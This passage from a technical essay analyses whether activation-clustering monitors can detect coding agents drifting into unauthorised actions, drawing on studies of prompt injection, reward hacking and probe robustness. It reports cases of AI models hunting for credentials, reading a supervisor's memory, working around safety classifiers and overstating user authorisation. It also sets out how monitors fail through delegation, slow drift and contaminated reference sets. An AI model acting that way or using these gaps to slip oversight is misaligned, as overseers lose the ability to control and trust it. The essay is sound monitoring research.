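The monitor now raises about 27,700 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 3,000 is real. At five minutes each, checking them would take a person more than 2,300 hours. Corrections for repeated testing, better thresholds and betting-based tests could remove at most the 700 alarms in the last row. The other 27,000 are correct reports of a context change, which is what the overseer designed the monitor to detect. A higher threshold would remove some of them, but it would probably also remove some of the nine real alarms.

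Half of the alarms would be real only if the monitor went off in no more than about one in 11,000 harmless runs. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, an overseer would need about 33,000 normal runs to set a threshold that strict.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common unauthorised changes are. In the UK government test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the monitor performed equally well on runs like those, nearly half of its alarms would be real. It might be useful in tests of risky behaviour, or for agents stuck on impossible tasks, even if it would raise too many false alarms to be useful across all of a company's ordinary coding jobs.

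People also stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

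Axelsson noted that his scenario fits some kinds of detection less well. An intruder who uses a stolen account for hours leaves far more than ten records, so a monitor has more evidence to combine. An agent that changes task and stays with the new one would also leave many records.

### Intruders in a command history

Computer scientists tried to catch that kind of intruder long before language models existed. In masquerade detection, a program learns how a person normally uses a computer and looks for signs that someone else has taken over the account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Computer Intrusion* (2001). They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They kept the first 5,000 commands from each of 50 users as a reference set, then inserted stretches of commands from the other 20 users into the remaining commands, without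 telling the people building the detectors where.

There were 40 intrusions, which made up just under 5% of the test data. Six methods scored the commands in blocks of 100.

| Method | What it looks for | False alarms | Intruder blocks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new to the user and rare among others | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the one before | 2.7% | 41.1% |
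| Hybrid Markov | Unusual patterns over about ten commands | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Sequence-Match | Ten-command sequences unlike the user's past ones | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly alongside the user's past ones | 5.0% | 34.2% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual pairs of successive commands | 6.7% | 69.3% |

Four of these methods were meant to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but none did. When Schonlau and colleagues later adjusted the thresholds to make the rate exactly 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of the intrusions within the first 100 commands and about 40% to 50% within 1,000. Half of the intruders stayed for 400 commands or fewer, so many of them would have left before the alarm.

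False alarms often came in long runs, probably because people also change what they are working on. The same persistence makes a simple CUSUM unreliable for agents. Updating the reference set helped the uniqueness and hybrid methods, but the compression method did worse because it was updated only with blocks that looked normal and gradually began flagging ordinary variation.

The experiment was deliberately hard. The intruders were ordinary users doing ordinary work, and the detectors had only the names of the commands, without the files or options. Activations contain far more information than command names do. But an agent that changes task is still the same model, whereas an intruder is a different person with different habits. Intrusions were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in practice. With intruders in 5% of the blocks, more than half of the uniqueness method's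 alarms were real. If only one block in 10,000 came from an intruder, about one alarm in 350 would be real at the same error rates.

Later researchers did better by choosing more carefully what to measure. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* modelled how people search a computer and detected every masquerader with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, though on a different dataset, collected on Windows computers. An intruder usually has to look for things that the owner already knows how to find. The agent with the failing test would also have to search for its passwords, but someone would have to think of that behaviour in advance to build a monitor that measured it.

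## Can it tell an unauthorised change from a permitted one?

An agent that deploys software may need to open a file of passwords and access keys. An agent trying to get into a system without permission may open the same file with the same command. Both steps concern the same topic and give the model much the same text, so their activations could easily fall in one cluster.

Unauthorised and permitted changes could still produce different activations. If the user has told the agent to leave credentials alone, its activations might reflect that instruction when it opens the credentials file. But the difference would have to be large enough to detect without labels, and researchers have mostly tested something easier.

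*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a detector that separated attempts to extract a credential from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged only 1.5% of the harmless ones. The detector records the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B just before the model begins to reply, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of 500 harmless prompts at several layers. A small network trained on labelled examples turns these distances into a score.

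The harmless prompts included legitimate requests to use tools, but their documents contained no secrets, so the detector could succeed by recognising that a prompt was about obtaining a secret. Chauhan and Revankar also left out credentials that an agent passes to a tool in a command, which is how a deployment agent would normally use them. Their result shows that interest in credentials is visible in activations, but they didn't test whether activations also show if the access is permitted.

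### Reading an instruction and acting on it

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) showed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a detector can get a high score without predicting what the agent will do. The test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, calendar entries and other material an agent reads. In one case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send an email first.

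Of the 280 cases, 40 were "clean", with no planted instruction. In 99, the agent read a planted instruction but didn't follow it, and in the other 141 it made the unsafe tool call. Sinha calls the presence of a planted instruction "exposure" and the agent's unsafe call "commitment". Each run had three steps, with the unsafe call at the third, so a monitor could warn at most two steps ahead.

The simplest monitor scored each new case by its distance to two centroids, one for the 141 unsafe cases and one for the other 139. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the planted instruction and 18 of the 40 clean cases. Its AUROC was 1.000 for separating the ignored attacks from the clean cases, but only 0.672 for separating the unsafe cases from the ignored attacks before the agent acted. The monitor had learned to detect that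 the model had read an attack, but it gave little indication of whether the model would comply.

The way the cases were pooled explains much of this. Let $\mu_U$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_C$ be the average activations of the unsafe, attacked-but-safe and clean cases. The second centroid, $\mu_R$, mixes 99 attacked-but-safe cases with 40 clean ones, so the gap between the two centroids is

$$\mu_U - \mu_R = (\mu_U - \mu_S) + \frac{40}{139}\,(\mu_S - \mu_C)$$

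The first term reflects commitment and the second reflects exposure. Exposure has a weight of only 0.29, but it contributes more than commitment if it moves the activations more than about 3.5 times as far.

Sinha then trained the monitors on the attacked cases alone, which removes the second term. The centroid monitor's AUROC for commitment rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A logistic classifier, a simple kind of probe, reached 0.853. The activations had contained information about the coming action all along, but the mixed comparison had hidden it. The visible text contained about as much:

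| Detector trained on attacked cases only | AUROC | AUROC on user tasks not seen in training | Safe cases flagged when catching 90% of unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, nearest centroid | 0.763 | 0.747 | 63% |
| Activations, logistic classifier | 0.853 | 0.795 | 34% |
| Text, simple word counts | 0.793 | 0.673 | 51% |
| Text, weighted words and word pairs | 0.855 | 0.780 | 39% |

Even the best of these would flag a third of the attacked cases in which the agent did nothing wrong. The centroid monitor was less accurate than the logistic one but scored higher in new conditions. It scored 0.756 against the logistic monitor's 0.572 on four other styles of attack, and 0.837 against 0.684 on a set of travel tasks. Only 15 of the travel cases were unsafe, so that comparison is rough.

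Two other models gave different results with the mixed comparison. On Mistral-7B, the monitor predicted commitment fairly well (0.835) but tended to rate attacked-but-safe cases as less suspicious than clean ones. On OLMo-2-7B, it detected both exposure (0.957) and commitment (0.785). Clean cases made up much less of the second group for these models, which lowers the weight on exposure in the formula to about 0.11 and 0.13. The number of clean cases a researcher includes can therefore change what a monitor detects. With attacked cases only, the logistic classifier scored 0.896 on Mistral and 0.912 on OLMo.

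This is a problem for activation clustering, because an overseer without labels can't remove the clean cases or choose any other comparison. The clusters reflect whatever varies most, and on Qwen that is more likely to be exposure than commitment. TaskTracker had the same limitation, since its distances were similar whether or not the model obeyed the planted instruction.

Sinha suggests that the choice of comparison might also explain a failure reported by Fomin, David and LeVi. They found a direction in activations that perfectly separated the examples they had built, but it gave no signal in any of 342 cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha didn't rerun their data, so this remains a possible explanation.

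The experiment does not closely match the example of the agent with the failing test. Every unsafe case began with an attacker's instruction, whereas that agent looks for a password because its work has stalled. Sinha also counted an action as unsafe only if the agent chose a forbidden tool. An agent that searches for passwords on the command line is using a tool it needs for its job, and only the contents of the command are wrong.

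### The same score in different situations

A monitor that could recognise a harmful tendency inside the model would still have to estimate whether the agent was about to act on it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied this in two simulated environments. One was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, to which they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The other was WebShop, an online shop where the risk is a bad purchase.

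The experiment used several versions of a Qwen model, each trained on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or a mixture of the two. A classifier trained on the two unmixed versions, Control (harmless only) and Hack (reward hacking only), used sparse autoencoder features to give each token a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1. The table shows the results in ALFWorld.

| Version | Mean internal score | Actions that exploited a loophole |
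|---|---|---|
| Control (harmless examples only) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hack (reward hacking only) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, and Mix10 cheated more often than Mix05 despite a far lower score. A Llama model trained only on reward hacking averaged 0.751 and never exploited a loophole. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a general tendency that affects behaviour only when the environment offers a way to cheat. That explanation is plausible when the environments differ, but all the versions in the table played the same modified game, so the available loopholes can't fully explain why Mix50 cheated so much more than Hack. The training mixture probably also changed how readily the tendency led to cheating.

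To predict the next action, Wilhelm and Kao combined internal measurements, $z_t$, with features of the situation, $c_t$:

$$P(\text{risky action at } t+1) = \sigma\left(w^\top [z_t, c_t] + b\right)$$

Here $w$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The internal measurements included the reward-hacking score and entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. The situation features included the step number, the type of the previous action, how much reasoning the agent could do, and whether there was a loophole to exploit.

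Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a ranking puts risky steps near the top. A random ranking's score equals the share of steps that are risky, so they reported the gain over that share. For bad actions of any kind, including invalid ones, the gain was 0.020 with the reward-hacking score alone, 0.102 with entropy alone, and 0.164 with all the features together.

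For explicit cheating, the situation features didn't help. The reward-hacking score alone gained 0.109, adding entropy raised this to 0.131, and using all the features lowered it to 0.111. If an overseer flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, the score alone would find 68% of the cheating and the full set of features 60%. The equation may be partly responsible, because it adds the effects of the score and the situation. A given rise in the score therefore changes the log-odds of cheating by the same amount whether or not a loophole is available. This doesn't capture Wilhelm and Kao's idea that the score matters mainly when there is a loophole. A version that multiplied the two might do better.

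An overseer could add "the record permits this action" to $c_t$, but nobody has tested that here. The WebShop results add little because Wilhelm and Kao saved only one predictor there and couldn't compare sets of features.

### Features of transgression

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes activation monitoring at a much larger scale. The company chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. It regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts into categories, and people read the most concerning groups.

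Unlike activation clustering, this method started with features and then grouped the flagged transcripts. Some features had activated for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about a concept or writing a story that involved it, so Anthropic removed those groups. This is the exposure problem again, and Anthropic dealt with it by having a model look at the transcripts.

One case closely resembles the password example. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a digitally signed code change), but the environment lacked the signing credentials. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the files for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

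A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the supervising program, and it grew stronger as the search went on. A feature for unsafe code peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory. An alarm tied to either feature could therefore have gone off before the model tried to access that memory. But Anthropic found no clear evidence in the activations that the model represented its actions as wrong, only signs that they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. A permitted security test might produce the same signs.

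In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the model planned to leave the setting for the user to add later. Features for secrecy and policy violation activated, although other evidence suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that these features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

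A feature for guilt and shame also activated when the model considered an acceptable action. A bug had left it without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution to the task. An overseer who relied on such features would have flagged this workaround, though Anthropic was still concerned about training a model to ignore a restriction that it represented as real.

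High activation can also accompany a decision not to act. In the credential search, Anthropic artificially strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code. The model searched less and often refused, calling the task unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. If natural changes in activation work similarly, a strong signal could come just before a credential search or just before a refusal to do one.

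A more promising comparison used transcripts that were similar until the model either took a destructive action without proper authorisation or stopped to think. Before the destructive actions, internal representations of positive emotions were stronger on average, and those linked to rigour and caution were weaker. This comes closer to measuring commitment, because the situations were similar but the next action differed. However, Anthropic reported average differences without detection rates, and compared the destructive actions with pausing, not with the same actions taken with permission.

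By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was using a different method. An investigating model read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. To help interpret them, it used a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a written description. Claude grouped the investigator's findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one group, the model being investigated took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it.

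This finding suggests that a model can internally represent whether an action is permitted, and that this representation can be wrong. A monitor that read the representation perfectly would still classify the actions the model wrongly represents as permitted as authorised. Other transcripts contained signs that the model represented its action as breaking the rules, so the internal signal might still catch some violations.

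Anthropic didn't say how often either pattern occurred, and the written descriptions can be unreliable. When Sinha used a natural language autoencoder's descriptions to predict whether Qwen would follow a planted instruction, the AUROC was 0.570, compared with 0.853 using the activations themselves. Using three descriptions of each activation instead of one raised the AUROC to about 0.70.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports scores for some of these internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judging model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more only if the internal descriptions connect a state to a specific choice or action. This threshold is similar to the distinction between exposure and commitment. For the belief that the model is being tested, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more. But cheema objects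 that the card includes little about how far this belief changed the model's behaviour, so the scores don't yet show that the connections are causal.

### Checking the change against a record

Since activations don't show whether a change was permitted, an overseer could use the monitor only to detect that the kind of work had changed. A second program would then compare the new work with a record of the user's instructions and the agent's access rules, and send only unexplained changes to a person.

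Suppose the record allows the agent with the failing test to edit the project, run tests, change settings on the test server and read the project's configuration file. The agent may log in only with its own account.

| What the agent does | Clustering alarm | Record | Result if only alarms trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the function and reruns the test | No | Allowed | Correctly left alone |
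| Deletes the failing test | No, because this is still coding | Unclear | Missed |
| Changes the test server's settings | Yes, after several steps | Allowed | Correctly cleared |
| Reads a database password in the configuration file | Perhaps not | Allowed | Correctly left alone |
| Searches other users' folders for access keys | Perhaps not, because this resembles administration | Forbidden | Probably missed |
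| Logs in with an administrator's password | Perhaps not | Forbidden | Probably missed |

The record removes the false alarm about the server settings, but it can't help with a change that never sets off the alarm. If the monitor accepts administration as normal for the rest of the job once the check has cleared the server work, a password search that falls in the same cluster will no longer raise the score. If it resets the score and keeps the old reference set, the earlier CUSUM will go off again about every nine steps of permitted server work.

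It might be better to treat the alarm as a reason for closer supervision. Once the agent moved into administration, the second program would check every later command against the record, including the search through other users' folders, even if the activations showed no further change. This would take more computation, but only in runs where the alarm had gone off.

The second program could greatly reduce review time. In the earlier base-rate example, the monitor raised about 27,700 false alarms and nine real ones in 100,000 runs. If the second program upholds 1% of the false alarms and dismisses 5% of the real ones, about 277 false alarms and eight or nine real ones remain. A person could review those in about 24 hours, instead of the more than 2,300 hours needed for all the alarms.

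The same program could check all 100,000 runs without waiting for an alarm. At the same error rates, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and find nine or ten real changes. Using the clustering monitor first would cut the false alarms by almost three quarters but miss about one more real change. This assumes that the program is equally accurate on every run. It would probably make most of its mistakes when the agent had changed task, because permission is harder to judge then. The monitor selects those runs, so the real reduction in false alarms could be much smaller.

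### Errors that would remain

Records of permission are often incomplete. A developer who writes "Fix the failing test" might reasonably expect the agent to change a database setting if necessary, or to leave it alone. If the second program treats unmentioned actions as forbidden, it will interrupt useful work, but if it treats them as permitted, it may allow an agent to do anything the developer didn't think to forbid.

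A rule about which tools an agent may use is easy to enforce but may be too coarse. In Sinha's test, a list of forbidden tools caught every unsafe call as soon as the call was visible, because the choice of tool was what made it unsafe. But a coding agent uses the same command line to run tests and to search for keys, so the rule would also have to cover file paths, accounts and destinations. Even that might not be enough, because the agent might read the database password to find out which database the test uses, which is allowed, and then use it 20 steps later to log in somewhere else. To catch this, the second program would have to track the password from the file to the login.

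The record must also come from a source other than the agent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related problems affected fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. If the second program relied on the agent's account of its instructions, it would approve such actions. User messages can be ambiguous too. "But you did it before!" might be taken as permission to sign the commit, but it hardly authorises the agent to search another program's memory. Sinha describes CaMeL, a system that avoids part of this problem by working out the permitted actions and data flows from the user's original request before the agent reads any untrusted material.

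Finally, the check can come too late, because the CUSUM has a delay of about nine steps. An overseer could require a check before every login, deletion or transfer of data, regardless of the activations. That would protect the most dangerous steps but make the clustering alarm redundant for them. The alarm could still help with long stretches of activity in which no single command breaks a rule, provided the model's activations differ enough during them.

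## When would the clusters mislead?

An activation-clustering monitor can raise a false alarm if the agent's activations shift while it is still doing the same task. It can also miss a change of task if the activations stay in familiar clusters. Researchers have measured several causes of shifts without a change of task, mostly in conversations. There is less evidence on missed changes, and much of it comes from probes or from other kinds of data.

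### Conversations that change the activations

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. They trained a classifier to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure was the margin

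$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one. A negative margin means that false answers now score as more factual than true ones.

They then placed a prewritten conversation before the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed fairly stable, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representations switched with the side it was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The shift therefore seems to depend on the model's role as well as the subject.

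Gemma 3 12B gave similar but weaker results, and the 4B version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues could test Qwen3 14B only with a simpler prompt, in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for false answers, but the direction flipped there too.

A direction can flip while the whole vector stays close to its centroid, so a flipped direction doesn't prove that clusters would move. But an unsupervised method for finding the same direction often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on the basic science questions, so learning without labels gave no protection. The agent with the failing test might go from writing code to criticising its own code, and a monitor whose clusters reflected the agent's role would flag a context change. An overseer could add late steps and every normal role to the reference set, but would have to record and check many long jobs, and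 the monitor would then accept a wider range of activations as normal.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured shifts of role more directly. They recorded a model's average activations as it played up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and as it behaved normally. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

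They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. The activations moved little along this axis in coding and writing, but moved far from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models tested, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, showed this pattern.

This is encouraging for a coding agent, but 15 turns is short and the conversations were ordinary chat. The main directions that distinguish characters also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat, so activations in the coding conversations could have changed a lot in other directions.

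The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous turn. Position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the model has just read. An agent has usually just read a tool result, so a bug report from a distressed customer might briefly shift its position during ordinary coding.

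An overseer could remove this direction from every vector before clustering, but that would discard useful information. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

### Long coding sessions and compaction

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied sessions closer in length to a long agent job. They collected 57 real sessions from two coding agents, mostly software work. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A judging model scored from 0 to 3 how much the answer sounded like the standard assistant, so the scores measure behaviour rather than activations.

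In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after meaningless filler of the same length. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165. The gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on the judge, and its direction varied across five judges.

The sessions contained 169 compactions, where the software replaced the agent's earlier transcript with a summary. The average gap changed by only −0.03 points after a compaction, so compaction doesn't reliably reset this drift. An overseer shouldn't use the next few steps as a fresh baseline, because the agent may not be back in its starting state.

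Compaction could make the activations jump even if the agent goes straight back to the same test, because it replaces many thousands of tokens of code and logs with a short summary. This is conjecture, and the agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its activations. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, its answers didn't become more assistant-like.

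The monitor could ignore alarms for a few steps after each compaction, but it would then miss a password search during those steps. Adding post-compaction steps to the reference set avoids this problem, but collecting enough examples would take many sessions, because the sessions averaged only three compactions each.

### Context length, language and file format

Activations can change as the context gets longer. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations grew steadily with position in a text, and that the correlations between activations at different tokens also depended on position. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote a long text in several sections, and the similarity of its activations to those at the start fell to about 0.34 by 10,000 tokens (1 means the same direction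 and 0 means unrelated).

An agent's context can pass 10,000 tokens after it reads just two log files. The overseer could compare each step only with reference steps at a similar context length, but dividing the reference steps into ten length bands would leave only about a tenth of the data in each. Long contexts also take a lot of compute to process. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that including contexts of up to a million tokens made training a probe 22 times as expensive.

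Lubana and colleagues offer another possible remedy. They train a network to split each activation into a part that the earlier context predicts and a part that is new. The predictable part followed the events in a story, so it might also follow an agent's task. The overseer would have to train this network for each model and then test it on agents.

The evidence on language is mixed and comes from probes and related methods. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that content words used clusters of features shared across five languages, while prepositions used language-specific ones. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), probes trained in one of 17 languages did worse on languages with a more different grammar. The correlation between grammatical difference and performance was −0.66, or −0.47 without four languages whose probes failed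 even in their own language. *PRISM* (2026) tested directions that change how tool-calling models behave. A direction found in one language kept its full effect in other languages on Qwen, but only about half of it on Llama. Turkish comments in a project might therefore shift the activations for ordinary coding, by an amount that depends on the model.

File format might mislead the clusters, but this is conjecture. If the agent with the failing test opens a long configuration file to make the same repair, clusters that follow vocabulary might classify that step as administration. The nearest evidence is *Latent Undertow* (2026), which found that ordinary typos could make a probe fail while the model's response stayed practically the same.

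The obvious remedy for both language and format is to add more examples to the reference set, but each addition also makes more activity count as normal. Once the set includes long files of settings, a long file of access keys may count as normal too.

### Updates to the model

An update to the model can move the activations for every task at once. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. Newly trained probes typically recovered 98% of the loss, which means that the activations still contained the information in a different place.

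AUROC can hide a serious failure, though. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the models without changing the thresholds. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main tests, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount $c$ to every score $s$, the order stays the same, but more harmless scores pass the threshold $T$:

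$$P(s + c \geq T) > P(s \geq T) \quad \text{for } c > 0$$

If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations would produce the rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%. In a 1,000-step coding job, a monitor with the same error rates would go from 10 false alarms to about 150.

The most reliable remedy is to run stored normal examples through the updated model and set the threshold again. In one phase of Shire and Kim's tests, this restored the intended rate in all nine cases. A clustering monitor would also need new clusters, which means processing every reference transcript again.

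Duan tried a less demanding method, learning a mapping from the new activations to the old ones using unlabelled prompts. This repaired AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that such mappings often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so the overseer would still have to reset the threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes describing each activation by its similarity to other examples, which could make a monitor easier to transfer to another model. The overseer would still need each new model's activations for those examples.

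### Slow changes

The remaining failures are missed changes. Hinder and colleagues distinguish abrupt drift from two slower kinds. In incremental drift, the data changes smoothly. In gradual drift, old and new kinds of data alternate, and the new kind becomes more common. An agent that takes on more and more server work between edits would fit gradual drift.

A reference set that updates during the job can absorb this change. Suppose the share of administration rises steadily from 8% to 50% over 1,000 steps, and the monitor compares the current share with the average over the last 200 steps. That average reflects the agent's work about 100 steps earlier, when the share was only about 4 percentage points lower. If the share changes by $r$ per step and the window contains $W$ steps, the monitor sees a gap of only about

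$$\frac{rW}{2}$$

A fixed reference set would show the full 42-point rise by the end. A longer window also widens the gap, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes.

An agent may also forget its instructions slowly. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes coding agents that gradually forget a user's constraints, such as a request to verify work before claiming success, over hundreds to thousands of turns. An agent could forget an instruction to leave credentials alone in the same way, without its work changing at any single step.

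An overseer can keep a fixed reference set alongside the updating one. This may add little computation, since *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested both kinds on large datasets and reports that a fixed reference substantially reduces computation. The main drawback is the time people spend checking alarms about legitimate new work.

### Harmful work that looks normal

The agent with the failing test might add a hidden administrator account to the login code. It would still be editing a function, so even a perfect detector of context changes would not flag the edit.

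The same problem affects detectors trained to look for harm. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security requests and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes for deceptive intent caught a deceptive model but largely missed a harmful one that wasn't deceptive. In the middle layers, the harmful model scored close to an honest one.

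Changing the number of clusters or the threshold wouldn't solve this. The overseer would again need mandatory checks on particular actions, in this case every change to login code, and these checks would delay legitimate work.

### Rare steps in a long window

An agent may search for a password, use it and return to coding within a few steps. An average over 200 steps would dilute these, much as an average over one step dilutes a single sentence. CUSUM can also miss them. In the earlier example, three steps in the "none" category would raise the sum by only 6.9, below the threshold of 9.21, and a return to editing would quickly lower it again.

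Kramár and colleagues measured how badly this problem can affect probes. They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long prompts by placing such requests before, after or among large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combined tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
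|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest score avoids diluting the signal from a short attack, but it can cause many false alarms. One version that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The ten-token windows worked much better and needed only short prompts for training.

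A clustering monitor could likewise look for the most unfamiliar group of three or four steps, in addition to averaging over a long window. The benefit would probably be smaller than it was for these probes, because they were trained on labelled attacks. In a long job, the most unfamiliar group of steps might just as easily come from an odd log file as from an attack.

### Work passed to another agent

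The agent could also ask a second agent to "get the database connection working". If the second agent searches for passwords, the first one's activations reflect only a request and a reply, which might both look like ordinary coding. This failure is conjecture, because none of these studies tested a clustering monitor on delegated work, but it is plausible because the first model never processes the commands that the second one runs.

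The direct remedy is to monitor every agent on the job. But each model needs its own reference set, and every extra monitor adds false alarms. If the second agent runs through another company's API, the overseer may not have access to its activations.

In that case, the overseer could run the second agent's transcript through a model whose activations are available. Lampinen and colleagues found similar shifts whether Gemma had taken part in a conversation or had only processed one written by another model. This suggests that replaying a transcript could reveal some changes of context. But the overseer would have to pay to process the whole transcript again, and the model's activations might not match the second agent's.

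### Bad behaviour in the reference set

A monitor treats whatever is in its reference set as normal. If agents in earlier jobs often searched for passwords and nobody noticed, those steps could form a cluster, and the novelty alarm would not go off at the next search. Such steps could easily get into a reference set by accident. For example, a set recorded from OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in late June 2026 could have included agents attacking the company's package server.

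*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) says that training data for anomaly detectors is rarely free of anomalies in practice. *IMPACT* (2026), which tested detectors on data recorded over time, explains that models trained on data that contains anomalies tend to classify similar anomalies as normal.

When Shire and Kim reset a probe's threshold using 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts, ten harmful ones among them were enough to make the probe miss more than 98% of harmful prompts. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of the prompts, so it depended on roughly the ten highest scores, which came from the harmful prompts. Shire and Kim had deliberately chosen the highest-scoring harmful prompts as a worst case, and accidental contamination would usually do less damage. Altering a model's activations can also remove the signal a monitor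 relies on, and in some of their tests only a check with labelled harmful examples revealed this.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes removing suspicious examples before training the detector. For an agent, automatic cleaning might also remove rare but legitimate work, such as an approved password change, and similar work would then cause false alarms. People could check the reference jobs instead, but they would have to recognise the bad behaviour, and checking 3,000 jobs at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

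## Does it add anything to reading the transcript or training a probe?

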